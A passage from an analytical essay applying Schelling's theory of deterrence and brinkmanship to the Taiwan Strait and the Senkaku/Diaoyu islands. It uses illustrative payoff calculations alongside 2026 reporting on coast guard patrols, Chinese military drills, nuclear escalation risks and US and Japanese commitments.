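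The last condition is much looser, because Beijing decides when the possibilities have run out. The law therefore commits China to respond if Taiwan declares independence, but otherwise leaves it free to choose whether and when to attack. It also assures Taiwan of a high degree of autonomy after peaceful unification. People in Taiwan have reason to doubt this, because Beijing promised Hong Kong similar autonomy and then tightened its control there.

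The American commitment is deliberately vaguer. Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the People's Republic in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act of the same year provides for American arms sales and treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo as a matter of "grave concern", but it does not oblige the United States to fight. American governments have usually declined to say whether they would, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. Joe Biden said several times as president that the United States would defend Taiwan, and his officials then said that the policy had not changed.

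### Should Washington promise to fight?

In 2020 the American foreign-policy analysts Richard Haass and David Sacks argued for a clear pledge to intervene, because China had become strong enough to doubt that the United States would do so. Their argument is partly supported by the attacker-defender game described earlier, in which the attacker stays away once it puts the chance of a fight above one in six. A pledge could prevent a war if Beijing's estimate of that chance is close to its own threshold, but would add little if the estimate is already far above it.

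Strategic ambiguity is also a poor substitute for the uncertainty Schelling recommended. His threat worked because a government might lose control of events, but ambiguity leaves the decision with the president. Beijing may guess that a president who is free to choose will not fight a nuclear power. American ships and aircraft near Taiwan create the kind of risk Schelling had in mind, because China might hit them in the first hours of an invasion, whatever the president had promised.

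A pledge that made Taipei sure of American protection might lead it to take risks like the one Chiang Kai-shek took when he crowded Quemoy with his best soldiers, which bound the United States to the island. Washington could make the pledge conditional on Taiwan not declaring independence, but it would then have to judge whether Taiwan had kept the condition, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

The more serious objection concerns assurance. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, three American specialists on China, argued in 2023 that Beijing must believe it will not lose Taiwan for good if it holds back. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that Beijing values the present situation at 0 and taking Taiwan without American intervention at 20. It values a war with the United States at −100 and the permanent loss of Taiwan at −40. Let *p* be the chance that the United States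 fights, and *s* the chance that Taiwan slips away for good if China does not attack. Attacking is worth 20 − 120*p* and waiting is worth −40*s*, so Beijing does better to wait when

*p* > (20 + 40*s*) / 120

If *s* is 20 percent, *p* has to be above about 23 percent to deter China, so a 30 percent chance of American intervention is enough. Suppose Washington then makes a pledge that raises *p* to 40 percent, but Beijing takes it as the first step towards recognising an independent Taiwan, and *s* rises to 80 percent. The threshold is now about 43 percent, so China attacks even though American intervention has become more likely. If Washington had kept *s* at 20 percent, the same pledge would have strengthened deterrence.

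Taiwan's voters also affect *s*. In the local elections of 28 November 2026, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, whose leader Beijing calls a separatist, won 10 of the island's 22 top-level local governments, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the national elections of 2028. The main opposition party kept Taipei and New Taipei, so Beijing has some reason to be patient, though perhaps less than before.

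Washington's silence on Taiwan has not been consistent. Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes American policy towards Taiwan as in flux after that summit and a series of other visits. They said little about the island when they met again in September (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). The US ambassador to China, David Perdue, insisted that Trump had changed nothing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* argues that American leaders should settle on a consistent posture soon. That seems right whichever posture they choose, because a rival can interpret a silence that has lasted for decades much better than one that changes with each summit.

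Schelling's reasoning modestly supports keeping the ambiguity. A war would do so much harm that a moderate chance of American intervention ought to deter it, and a pledge might weaken the assurance that Beijing also needs. But this works only if Beijing believes American forces could still affect the outcome. If it expected to seize Taiwan before they arrived, as German generals in 1914 expected to win before the British could make a difference, neither ambiguity nor a pledge would deter it much. Weapons and supplies that let Taiwan hold out longer would do more.

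### Who would have to fire first?

China could also try to force Taiwan to give in by controlling the island's shipping. A blockade is a military operation to close off the island, and governments generally regard it as an act of war. In a quarantine, coast guard ships would stop or redirect traffic in the name of customs or safety law and let much of it through. Kennedy used the milder word "quarantine" for a naval operation around Cuba in 1962, but a Chinese quarantine might involve few warships, at least at first.

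China took a step in this direction on 6 June 2026, when state media announced a "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation" in the waters east of Taiwan. Beijing was angry that Japan and the Philippines planned to negotiate a maritime boundary there without China. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says China Coast Guard patrols to its east are 'provocative act'* (2026) quotes Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, comparing the operation to "casting a large spider's web over the area". Taiwan's coast guard sent ships to warn the Chinese ships away and said it had expelled them from restricted waters.

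Blanchard (2026), in *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*, reported from Taipei that the Chinese ships asked merchant vessels where they had come from and where they were going, and claimed jurisdiction over them. After four days, state media declared the patrol over and, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated* (2026), said it had "inspected 198 passing vessels" and corrected violations by three. If "inspected" mostly meant questioned, as the Taiwanese account suggests, the captains gave up very little by answering. But each answer helps China claim that ships in those waters report to it.

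This is an administrative form of salami tactics. On 4 July a second group of ships took over. *China Coast Guard continues law enforcement patrols east of Taiwan Island* (张, 2026) reports that a coast guard spokesman called the patrols routine and said the first group had been protecting fishermen, including Taiwanese ones. The "special" operation had become a routine one in four weeks. *China launches coast guard patrol east of Taiwan despite international pushback* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two of the Chinese ships were then 54 nautical miles off the port of Hualien, outside Taiwan's restricted waters, with two Taiwanese ships in position to sail alongside them.

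Taiwan had meanwhile tried to pass the decision back to China. Reuters' *Taiwan ships should ignore boarding requests by China coast guard, Taipei says* (2026) reports that on 1 July Hsieh Ching-chin, a deputy head of Taiwan's coast guard, said Taiwanese ships should ignore Chinese demands to board them and that his own vessels would step in if necessary. If a merchant ship ignores a Chinese captain, he has to board it by force or let it go, so in Schelling's terms he has the last chance to avoid a clash.

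In a real quarantine that last chance would pass back and forth.

| What one side does | What the other side must do to resist |
|---|---|
| China orders ships bound for Taiwan to report to it | Captains ignore the order |
| Chinese coast guard ships block or board those that ignore it | Taiwan puts its own ships in the way |
| Taiwan escorts merchant ships into port | China rams or fires on the escorts |
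| Chinese warships close the approaches to the ports | Taiwan or the United States fires on them, or tries to sail through |
| American warships join the escort | China attacks the US Navy |

The last step would repeat the American escorts to Quemoy in 1958, and Taiwan is preparing for the earlier steps. MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan's navy and coast guard practised escorting a merchant ship to east coast ports while a minesweeper cleared the way, their first such drill together.

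China could enforce a quarantine of Taiwan without stopping every ship. Suppose a shipping company would lose 50 times its profit from a voyage to Taiwan if China detained the ship. The company would stop sailing once it put the chance of detention above about 2 percent, so China could scare off much of the trade by seizing one ship in fifty. If Taiwan's government promised to cover 80 percent of the loss, the company would keep sailing until the chance reached about 9 percent. An insurance fund may therefore do as much as another warship to defeat a quarantine.

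A quarantine is still compellence, with all the difficulties Schelling described. If Beijing demanded unification, Taiwan's leaders would have to give up their state to comply, and they might prefer to ration fuel for months. Delay would also allow the United States to send ships and organise sanctions. If Beijing demanded only customs forms, Taiwan might comply, but China would have gained only paperwork. A quarantine appeals to Beijing because it can call one off without much embarrassment by announcing that the inspections are complete, which it could not do after landing an army in Taiwan.

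The routine contact also gives both sides some practice at keeping clashes small. Taipei complained about the patrols through third countries and private channels as well as in public, according to the Taipei Times' *Concerns over Chinese sea operations raised with Beijing, MAC says* (2026). Those channels would matter a great deal if a boarding went wrong.

### The ships and missiles of November 2026

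The Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, collects the figures that Taiwan's government publishes. Its count for November 2026 (Connell 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*) can support very different headlines.

| Chinese activity around Taiwan | November 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Military flights | 294 | 232 in October; 402 in November 2025 |
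| Flights on the busiest day | 49 | 42 on the next-busiest day of 2026 |
| Flights on Taiwan's election day | 0 | |
| Warships per day, on average | 7.67 | The highest month of 2026 |
| Coast guard patrols off the east coast | 2 | |

China flew more than in any other month of 2026 but 27 percent less than in the same month a year earlier. It flew very little during the week of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The pressure therefore rises and falls with diplomacy, which suggests that the leadership controls it fairly closely.

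AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which Taiwanese officials described a much larger exercise farther out. A senior security official said that China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region early in the month, and that they had practised attacks on other militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official said the exercise was larger than Justice Mission 2025, one of two exercises around Taiwan that China had named and announced the year before, and that a submarine in the Yellow Sea had fired an intercontinental-range missile into mainland China.

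The only source for the missile launch is that unnamed official, and China's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Koo confirmed publicly that a Chinese aircraft carrier group had held drills in the western Pacific, which Beijing called routine. Specialists disagree about how to interpret the rest of the activity. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, treat it as one of China's largest exercises in the region. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks it was probably several operations that happened to overlap.

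The Taiwanese official compared China to a bank robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, so that the teller sees it without setting off the alarm. But a robber also tells the teller what he wants, and China made no particular demand in November. Richard Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969 suggests that a signal achieves little when the other side has to guess its meaning. If the purpose was training, however, China didn't need to make a demand.

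Frequent large drills create a different danger, because China could prepare an attack under cover of an exercise. If China sends out a large fleet every autumn, Taiwan learns very little from seeing it, whereas a fleet sent only before a war would be a clear warning. Taiwan can exhaust itself by mobilising every year, or get used to the ships and risk being unprepared for an attack.

### Nuclear weapons as a last resort

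A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional weapons, and each government would hope to keep it conventional. The most obvious route to nuclear use starts when one of them is losing. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, reports that American strategists expect Beijing, if it faces conventional defeat, to threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States stop.

The earlier formula for the greatest risk a government will accept shows why they worry. Suppose nuclear war again counts as a loss of 1,000. A Chinese leader who expected a failed invasion to end his rule might count conceding as a loss of 300, and could then tolerate up to a 30 percent risk of nuclear war. He could explode a nuclear weapon over the open sea, or use one against an American fleet or base, and hope that Washington would be more frightened than he was.

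The United States might be the losing side instead. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, and a president who had lost several aircraft carriers might consider using them against an invasion fleet. Schelling wrote his 1961 advice on Berlin for a similar situation, in which a distant power cannot hold a place with conventional forces. The objections Gavin and Nitze raised to it apply here too, since nobody knows whether China would interpret an American nuclear explosion as a message or as the start of a full attack.

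### Attacks on missiles that may or may not be nuclear

In 2017, the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge described another way a war over Taiwan could become nuclear, without either side deciding to raise the nuclear risk. To protect Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy the missiles, radars and command posts China was using to attack their ships and bases. China's nuclear and conventional missiles belong to the same branch of its armed forces, and one of them, the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might also sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Each of these attacks could make sense in a conventional war, but together they could weaken China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

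Beijing would then have to guess what Washington was trying to do. Suppose it begins the war thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the Americans mean to destroy its nuclear forces, and that an attack on a shared missile base is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. One such attack raises the estimate to about 10 percent, three raise it to about 30 percent and five to about 63 percent. These figures exaggerate the effect, because strikes in the same campaign aren't independent evidence, but the estimate would still rise even if no American commander intended it to.

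A government in that position might use a few nuclear weapons while it still had them, probably to shock the Americans into stopping. Talmadge did not claim that this would happen automatically. She argued that the physical damage matters less than what Chinese leaders believe about American aims, which they would be judging while the United States was bombing their country.

In her argument, two kinds of deterrence conflict. American forces deter an invasion best by being able to defeat it, and they can defeat it more easily if they strike missile bases in China. But those strikes are also the most likely to make Beijing fear for its nuclear weapons. Washington could order its forces not to attack certain bases and submarines, though it would then lose more ships. It would have to decide this in advance and somehow let Beijing know.

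### Why Chinese strategists worry less

For a 2019 article, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel read Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts. They found that these experts mostly thought a war with the United States would stay conventional. The experts did not think a nuclear war could be kept small once it had started, so they expected both governments to avoid starting one. Chinese military planning covered retaliation and had no clear place for limited nuclear attacks of the kind Schelling had recommended.

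Americans, by contrast, worried more that a conflict would escalate to nuclear war and were more confident that they could limit one. Cunningham and Fravel thought this combination of Chinese and American views was dangerous. China might hit American satellites or bases without realizing that it was approaching the nuclear threshold. If the United States then used one or two nuclear weapons as a signal, it would be signaling to a government that did not believe a nuclear war could be kept small.

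This evidence weakens the first route more than the second. If Chinese leaders really think that nuclear use would escalate out of control, they have good reason not to try it as a bargaining move, although a frightened leader may not follow the textbooks. The evidence does little to weaken Talmadge's argument, because she describes leaders who think the other side has already begun to attack their nuclear forces.

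The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, adds to the confusion because it covers making an opponent submit as well as keeping it from acting. Chinese officers may therefore describe a naval drill around Taiwan as *weishe* and mean that it should both stop the island from moving towards independence and push it towards unification. Readers who see only "deterrence" in the translation will miss the second aim. Schelling coined "compellence" to separate the two aims, but the broader Chinese term has some merit in a dispute where each side thinks it is defending the status quo.

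### No first use and a growing arsenal

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. If everyone believed this, Americans would not fear that China might use them first if it were losing a war. But the promise alone is a weak commitment, because a government facing defeat would lose little by breaking it. Better evidence came from China's small force and its practice, for decades, of storing most warheads apart from the missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult.

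China has since built fields of missile silos in its deserts and can launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. On 6 July 2026 one of its submarines fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, and Beijing announced the launch within the hour, according to the state-run Global Times (Guo and Liang, 2026, *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*). A Chinese analyst quoted in the article said the missile's range was probably more than 8,000 kilometres. The force is growing despite a purge of senior officers. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises the US defence department's view that China's armed forces are still progressing towards their goals for 2027, which include being able to fight over Taiwan.

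By Schelling's reasoning, the United States should welcome part of this. A Chinese force that could survive any attack would give Beijing less reason to panic if a missile base were hit, so the danger Talmadge described should shrink. But the same force could make Beijing more willing to start a conventional war, if it believed that neither side would dare to use nuclear weapons. Snyder's paradox applies here as it does to a disputed reef, but the stakes are much higher. And if China keeps some missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack, they will be harder to destroy but more likely to be launched by mistake.

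Which effect is larger depends partly on why China is building the weapons, and the two governments barely agree on how to judge that. Zhao explains that Chinese analysts call a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war. By that standard they consider their own strategy defensive and the American one threatening, since Washington openly reserves the right to strike first and tries to limit the damage an enemy could do in return. American officials regard limiting damage as ordinary prudence. They suspect that China, which has not explained its expansion, will use the new weapons for coercion as any other nuclear power would.

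Each side's view is reasonable from its own position, so Zhao calls much of this a security dilemma, in which a step that makes one side feel safer makes the other feel less safe. He sees little prospect of an arms treaty soon and puts more hope in each government examining how its own policies look from abroad. Cunningham's co-author Ven Bruusgaard (2026), in *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, likewise warns against misjudging when a rival would use nuclear weapons first.

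China may benefit if Washington doubts its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because American forces would then fight more cautiously near the Chinese coast. But Washington would also plan to destroy Chinese missiles early, which would make the route to nuclear war that Talmadge describes more likely.

### What happened in the war games

No two nuclear powers have fought a war on this scale, so researchers have simulated one. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of a series of war games. They added nuclear weapons to an existing game about a conventional invasion of Taiwan and had teams play the Chinese and American leaderships.

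The teams playing China felt the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did more to dissuade them than American nuclear threats. The United States and its partners could reach an acceptable outcome but not total victory, and in some games the fighting escalated to general nuclear war. The organisers concluded that Washington should prepare both to win the conventional war and to offer Beijing a face-saving way out.

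These games are better evidence about how a nuclear crisis could develop than about how likely one is. Players know that nobody will die, and those who play Chinese leaders in an American game may share American assumptions about them, including the expectation that China would resort to nuclear weapons if it were losing. Cunningham and Fravel's Chinese sources give reason to doubt that expectation. The games also begin with an invasion, so we can learn little from them about a coast guard quarantine, in which both sides might back down many times before anyone fired.

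Still, the finding about diplomacy deserves some weight because the players could have acted differently. A Chinese team that expected only defeat had a reason to gamble, and more American threats did not remove that reason.

### Who cares more about Taiwan?

Many people expect China to win a contest of nerve over Taiwan because the island matters more to China than to the United States. China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, and Americans live an ocean away. The argument resembles Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which the side that would lose more by conceding can accept more risk.

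But how much a government cares about Taiwan differs from how much it would lose by giving way at a given moment. Before a war, Beijing gives way by doing nothing. Taiwan's status stays the same, and a Chinese leader can say that unification will come later. Washington would give way by abandoning Taiwan to an attack, and its allies would draw conclusions about its commitments to them. After a failed invasion, the two governments' positions are very different from what they were before the war. The invented figures below again set nuclear disaster at a loss of 1,000.

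| Situation | China's loss from giving way | Risk China accepts | American loss from giving way | Risk the US accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 10 | 1% | 40 | 4% |
| During a failing invasion | 200 | 20% | 40 | 4% |

With these numbers, the United States has the advantage while it is deterring an attack but loses it once China has attacked and begun to fail, even though China values the island equally in both rows. This favours deterrence, because a country that only has to refrain from attacking can usually accept doing so. But it also means that we cannot use American resolve before a war to predict which side would yield during one.

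As in Powell's model, the more resolute side could still lose by misjudging the other. The table also leaves out Taiwan, which would lose the most. The United States would have nothing left to defend if Taiwan's people gave up in the first week. If they fought on, Washington would find it harder to abandon them, and Beijing could not end the war by frightening only the Americans.

The losses in the table can also change. Suppose Washington publicly promised not to recognise an independent Taiwan in return for a Chinese retreat, and this halved Beijing's loss from giving way, from 200 to 100. The risk that China would accept rather than give way would fall from 20 percent to 10. Kennedy did something similar when he promised not to invade Cuba. Such an offer would be hard to make to a country that had just attacked, and Taiwan might object strongly, but it would reduce the danger when another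 threat might increase it.

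## Can an American guarantee protect the uninhabited Senkaku/Diaoyu islands?

The United States has said that its defence treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus, but the islands are a severe test of extended deterrence. Unlike West Berlin, they have no American garrison and no population to protect, so it is hard to believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war over them.

The group consists of five islands and three rocks. *尖閣諸島* (2015), a Japanese briefing paper, puts their total area at about 5.56 square kilometres. The largest, Uotsuri, is 170 kilometres from both Taiwan and the Japanese island of Ishigaki, and 330 kilometres from the Chinese mainland.

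Japan says it spent ten years checking that no other state held the islands before it annexed them in January 1895. A Japanese businessman then started a settlement that grew to 248 people, according to the naval magazine 世界の艦船 (2013). The settlers mainly dried bonito, and all of them had left by 1940. The United States ran the islands after the Second World War and returned them to Japan in 1972. Japan also says nobody objected to its ownership until a UN survey in the late 1960s suggested there might be oil nearby.

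China says the islands have belonged to it since ancient times, and cites the records of Ming dynasty envoys who sailed past them. It also argues that Japan took them as part of its war against China in 1894–95 and should have given them back after 1945. *The Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands Dispute Between Japan and China* (Ahmed, 2026) also traces the dispute to that war and to the contested settlements after the Second World War. Taiwan makes much the same claim as China. Japan officially holds that there is no dispute to discuss.

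### Defending islands without saying who owns them

Article 5 of the US-Japan security treaty applies to an armed attack on territory under Japanese administration. Washington therefore only has to decide who administers the islands, and it can hardly deny that Japan does, because the United States itself handed them over to Japan. Its neutrality on ownership avoids a quarrel with Beijing and Taipei. It also gives China some assurance, since China can leave the islands alone without giving up its claim.

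The American promise to Japan raises the risk that Washington would accept to keep the islands. Suppose that losing the rocks would in itself be a loss of only 1 for the United States, and that nuclear disaster again counts as a loss of 1,000. The formula for the greatest risk a government will accept then gives a limit of 0.1 percent. If abandoning Japan would also damage American alliances, adding a loss of 30, the limit rises to 3.1 percent. In this example, most of the interest that makes the promise believable comes from the promise itself.

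China also has less reason to test the promise because the islands are worth little. If China valued them at 10, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war would cancel the gain.

### From a trawler to a president's promise

In 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the islands, and Japan detained its captain. A diplomatic crisis followed (Howe 2026, reporting for Reuters). Japan eventually released the captain without trial. This avoided a worse quarrel, but it may also have led Beijing to think that pressure worked. The research on reputation described earlier found that a government that yields over territory is more likely to face another territorial challenge.

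The next crisis came in September 2012, when the Japanese government bought three of the islands from their private owner for 2.05 billion yen. It hoped to stop Tokyo's nationalist governor, who had been planning to buy them himself, from using them to cause trouble. Beijing saw the purchase as Japan strengthening its hold on disputed territory and sent patrol ships.

China extended the contest to the air in 2013 by announcing an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, including the islands. In such a zone, a state expects foreign aircraft to identify themselves even outside its airspace. An airline that complies follows a Chinese rule above the islands without accepting China's claim to them.

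In 2014 Barack Obama publicly confirmed that the treaty covered the islands. His statement made it politically harder for the United States to back down, even though the treaty itself had not changed, because breaking a president's promise is more embarrassing for a country than abandoning an official's interpretation of a document. The statement could deter a Chinese landing, but it gave China little reason to withdraw its patrol ships.

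### The ships that come almost every day

A country's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from its coast, and its contiguous zone extends another 12. Chinese coast guard ships spend most of their time in the islands' contiguous zone, where foreign ships may sail freely.

| Period | Days with Chinese coast guard ships near the islands |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 355 of 366 |
| 2025 | 357 of 365 |
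| January to March 2026 | 90 of 90 |
| 1 to 20 August 2026 | 19 of 20 |

The figure for 2024 comes from RIPS, a Japanese security research institute, and the one for 2025 from the head of China's coast guard. The 2026 figures come from monthly tables, such as the Japan Coast Guard's *中国海警局に所属する船舶等による尖閣諸島接近（接続水域入域・領海侵入）状況* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, nearly four Chinese ships were near the islands on an average day.

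Weather may explain some of the gaps. A record run of 335 consecutive days ended in October 2025, and RIPS's *Statistical Data and Analysis (as of October 31)* suggests that the ships left to avoid rough seas. Sputnik's *日本：中國海警船在釣魚島附近連續航行中斷，或與颱風有關* (2026) reports that a 74-day run ended in October 2026 as a typhoon approached.

China is more careful about entering the territorial waters. Its ships did so on only five of the first 90 days of 2026. The Diplomat's *China Coast Guard Vessels Regularly Enter Territorial Waters of Disputed East China Sea Islands* (2025) describes monthly visits that look ceremonial. In both January and February, four ships went in on a single day. Such regular visits assert China's claim with little risk of surprising anyone.

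The more dangerous encounters involve Japanese fishing boats. On 26 November 2026, two Chinese ships tried to approach one, the fifth such case that year by the Japan Coast Guard's count. Another encounter began on 5 December, when two Chinese ships entered the territorial waters. They stayed until the following day, according to *4 Chinese Ships Enter Japanese Waters near Senkakus* (2026). Global Times' *CCG expels intruding Japanese boat from China’s Diaoyu Dao territorial waters* (2026) reports the Chinese coast guard's statement that its ships had expelled a Japanese boat, the *Tsurumaru*.

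The Straits Times' *Japan, China coast guards face off near disputed islands* (2026) reports that after a similar encounter on 7 July, each coast guard said it had driven the other side's vessels away. These rival accounts may help keep the peace, because both governments can tell their own people that they won and neither has to answer for a retreat.

The *Tsurumaru* belongs to Hitoshi Nakama, a right-wing member of the Ishigaki city council. Ding and Xu (2026), in *GT reporters accompany CCG vessel to deconstruct Japanese ships' 'holiday-provocation' pattern*, describe a voyage in April on which Japanese coast guard ships surrounded the boat to protect it while Chinese ships followed. The stand-off lasted nearly 24 hours. The reporters, who work for Chinese state media, treat such trips as a performance involving parts of the Japanese government. But Howe reports that Tokyo has been encouraging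 fishermen to stay away, so a more likely explanation is that a local politician can start a confrontation that his government doesn't want but feels obliged to join.

### What has the guarantee deterred?

China has not seized the islands, although they look like an easy target. Like the two reefs that the Philippines lost, they have disputed ownership and no garrison. In 2012, when China began continuous patrols around the islands, it also used coast guard ships to take control of Scarborough Shoal, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC normalizes law enforcement east of Taiwan* notes. China had similar tools in both places, and the United States had treaties with both Japan and the Philippines.

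The two cases differ in that Washington says its treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus themselves, whereas its treaty with the Philippines covers ships and crews more clearly than reefs. Japan's coast guard also stayed, while the Philippine ships left. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered, and the two probably work together. To take the islands, China would have to push past the Japanese ships or fire on them, and the American guarantee makes firing on them dangerous. China may also never have intended to land, since a small force on Uotsuri would be hard to supply and easy to bomb.

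The guarantee has not deterred the patrols because each one carries so little risk. Suppose each day of patrolling had a one in a million chance of leading to nuclear war. China's expected loss from a year of patrols would be about 0.36, far less than the value of 10 it placed on the islands in the earlier example.

The patrols are also a salami tactic that may weaken the guarantee, because the treaty covers the islands only while Japan administers them. If Chinese ships police the waters every day and Japanese fishermen stop coming, it becomes less clear who administers the islands. Sputnik's *媒體：兩艘中國海警船駛入釣魚島水域，逼近一艘日本漁船* (2026) makes a similar case for China, arguing that regular patrols have ended Japan's sole control and turned China's claim into actual jurisdiction.

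China's patrols have only partly worked. Tokyo's advice to fishermen is a gain for China, because Japan is using its own waters less to avoid trouble. But CNA's *中國海警連2天要求日本測量船停止在EEZ作業* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Japanese survey vessel about 80 kilometres from Uotsuri kept working even though Chinese ships repeatedly told it to stop. Washington also decides for itself whether Japan still administers the islands. The patrols cannot cancel the American promise, but they could give an excuse to a president who did not want to keep it.

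Green, Hicks and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia*, argue that Washington has too often tried to eliminate the risk in such contests. They say this encourages China by showing it that pressure short of war is safe. If China puts pressure on Japan's control of the Senkakus, they want American leaders to accept "calculated risk" and work more closely with Japan. Schelling's theory supports them, since China would find patrols less attractive if they might lead to a clash with the US Navy. But sending American warships to join the Japanese coast guard would also give China a reason to send its own navy, and both sides would lose the useful limit of relying on coast guards. I would hesitate to give up that limit to stop patrols that have not yet taken any land.

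The harder case is a landing by a few dozen unarmed Chinese who carry a flag and claim to be fishermen. This might not count as an armed attack, so Japan would probably have to remove them itself. If Chinese coast guard ships then blocked the Japanese police, Japan would have to choose between using force and leaving the group there. If it used force, the United States would have to decide whether a treaty that covers armed attacks applied to a fight that Japan might have started.

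### A sentence about Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Japanese forces might have to act in a "worst-case" scenario such as a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan. She said a blockade could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally under attack. No sitting prime minister had described such a specific case before, according to Johnson and Yoshida (2026) in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*. Her remark may help deter a blockade, because China now has more reason to expect two opponents. It also removed some of the ambiguity that had helped Beijing and Tokyo get on.

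China soon put pressure on Japan at the Senkakus. Nine days after the remarks, coast guard ships sailed in formation through the islands' waters, according to Marine Link's *China Coast Guard Sails in Formation Through Senkaku Islands* (2025). A radar incident followed in December. Such incidents can leave a lot to chance, because a pilot who detects a weapons radar pointed at his aircraft cannot tell whether a missile will follow and may have only seconds to react.

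Most of the pressure has been economic. China again banned Japanese seafood, warned its tourists not to visit Japan and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Johnson and Yoshida report that Japan's imports of Chinese yttrium oxide fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026.

This is compellence, and after a year it has not worked. To comply, Takaichi would have to retract her words publicly under pressure, and China might then conclude that Japan would stay out of a war over Taiwan. The demands are also open-ended. In November 2026 a Chinese spokesman said that Japan must correct its words and deeds on Taiwan, adopt a correct attitude to history and form "an objective and rational perception on China", according to Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026).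 Even if Japan retracted Takaichi's words, it could never prove that its perception of China had become rational enough.

Both governments have made some effort to ease tensions. In October 2026, specialists quoted in CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi’s ‘important neighbour’ message to China* (2026) thought the two governments were testing whether they could repair relations. Takaichi attended the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November but left without formal talks with Xi Jinping, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. She said there that Japan's basic position on Taiwan had not changed and declined to discuss hypothetical cases. That may be as close as she can come to a retraction, and Beijing did not accept it.

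On 2 December the Chinese military announced that it had flown a combat patrol over the East China Sea in response to Japanese provocations. *China Conducts Combat Readiness Air Patrol over East China Sea* (2026) notes that it is unusual for the military to name Japan in this way. The statement did not say when the patrol took place or which provocations it meant, so Tokyo would have to guess what it should stop doing.

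### An ally that can raise the risk

The calculations so far treat Japan and the United States as one player. In a crisis they would decide separately, and Japan is acquiring long-range missiles that could hit bases and ships far from its coast. In the podcast discussion *Allies, Escalation, and the Next Crisis in the Indo-Pacific* (Zala, Choi and colleagues, 2026), specialists from Australia, South Korea and Japan consider how such weapons could affect a nuclear crisis in which Washington and its allies disagree about what is happening.

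Suppose China has landed on Uotsuri, and Japan would lose 50 by accepting the landing, while the United States would lose 31, as before. Japan would then accept up to a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, and the United States up to about 3 percent. A missile strike on the Chinese bases supporting the landing carries a 4 percent risk.

| Who can order the strike? | Does it happen? | Risk the United States bears |
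|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | No | None from the strike |
| Japan by itself | Yes | 4%, more than it would have chosen |

China can work this out before it lands on the islands. If a Chinese leader valued them at 35, a 3 percent risk would not stop him but a 4 percent risk would. Japan's missiles therefore strengthen deterrence, because Japan cares more about the islands than the United States does and can carry out the threat itself. Strategists made a similar argument for giving nuclear weapons to West German troops. But if deterrence fails, Japan can expose the United States to a risk that Washington would have refused to take, as Chiang Kai-shek did at Quemoy. South Korea's plans to strike the North raise the same problem.

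Japan has good reasons to be careful, since it is within easy reach of Chinese missiles and would suffer first. It may also be less sure of American help if it starts a wider war than if it is attacked. In a real crisis, these fears might restrain Japan more than the table suggests.

Green and colleagues recommend that the United States take a constant part in its allies' decisions, to reduce both the allies' fear of being abandoned and Washington's fear of being dragged into a war. This would help Washington stop a strike it opposed, but it would also make it harder to persuade Beijing that Japan had acted alone. If a Japanese missile hit a base that held both nuclear and conventional weapons, Chinese commanders might not know who had fired it and would have good reason to suspect that the Americans had at least agreed to the strike.

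## Is North Korea practising brinkmanship as Schelling described it?

North Korea mentions nuclear weapons in almost every quarrel, whereas they stay in the background in the disputes over reefs and islands. In his essay for Arms Control Wonk, Joshua Pollack finds it remarkable how closely North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, follows Schelling's reasoning.

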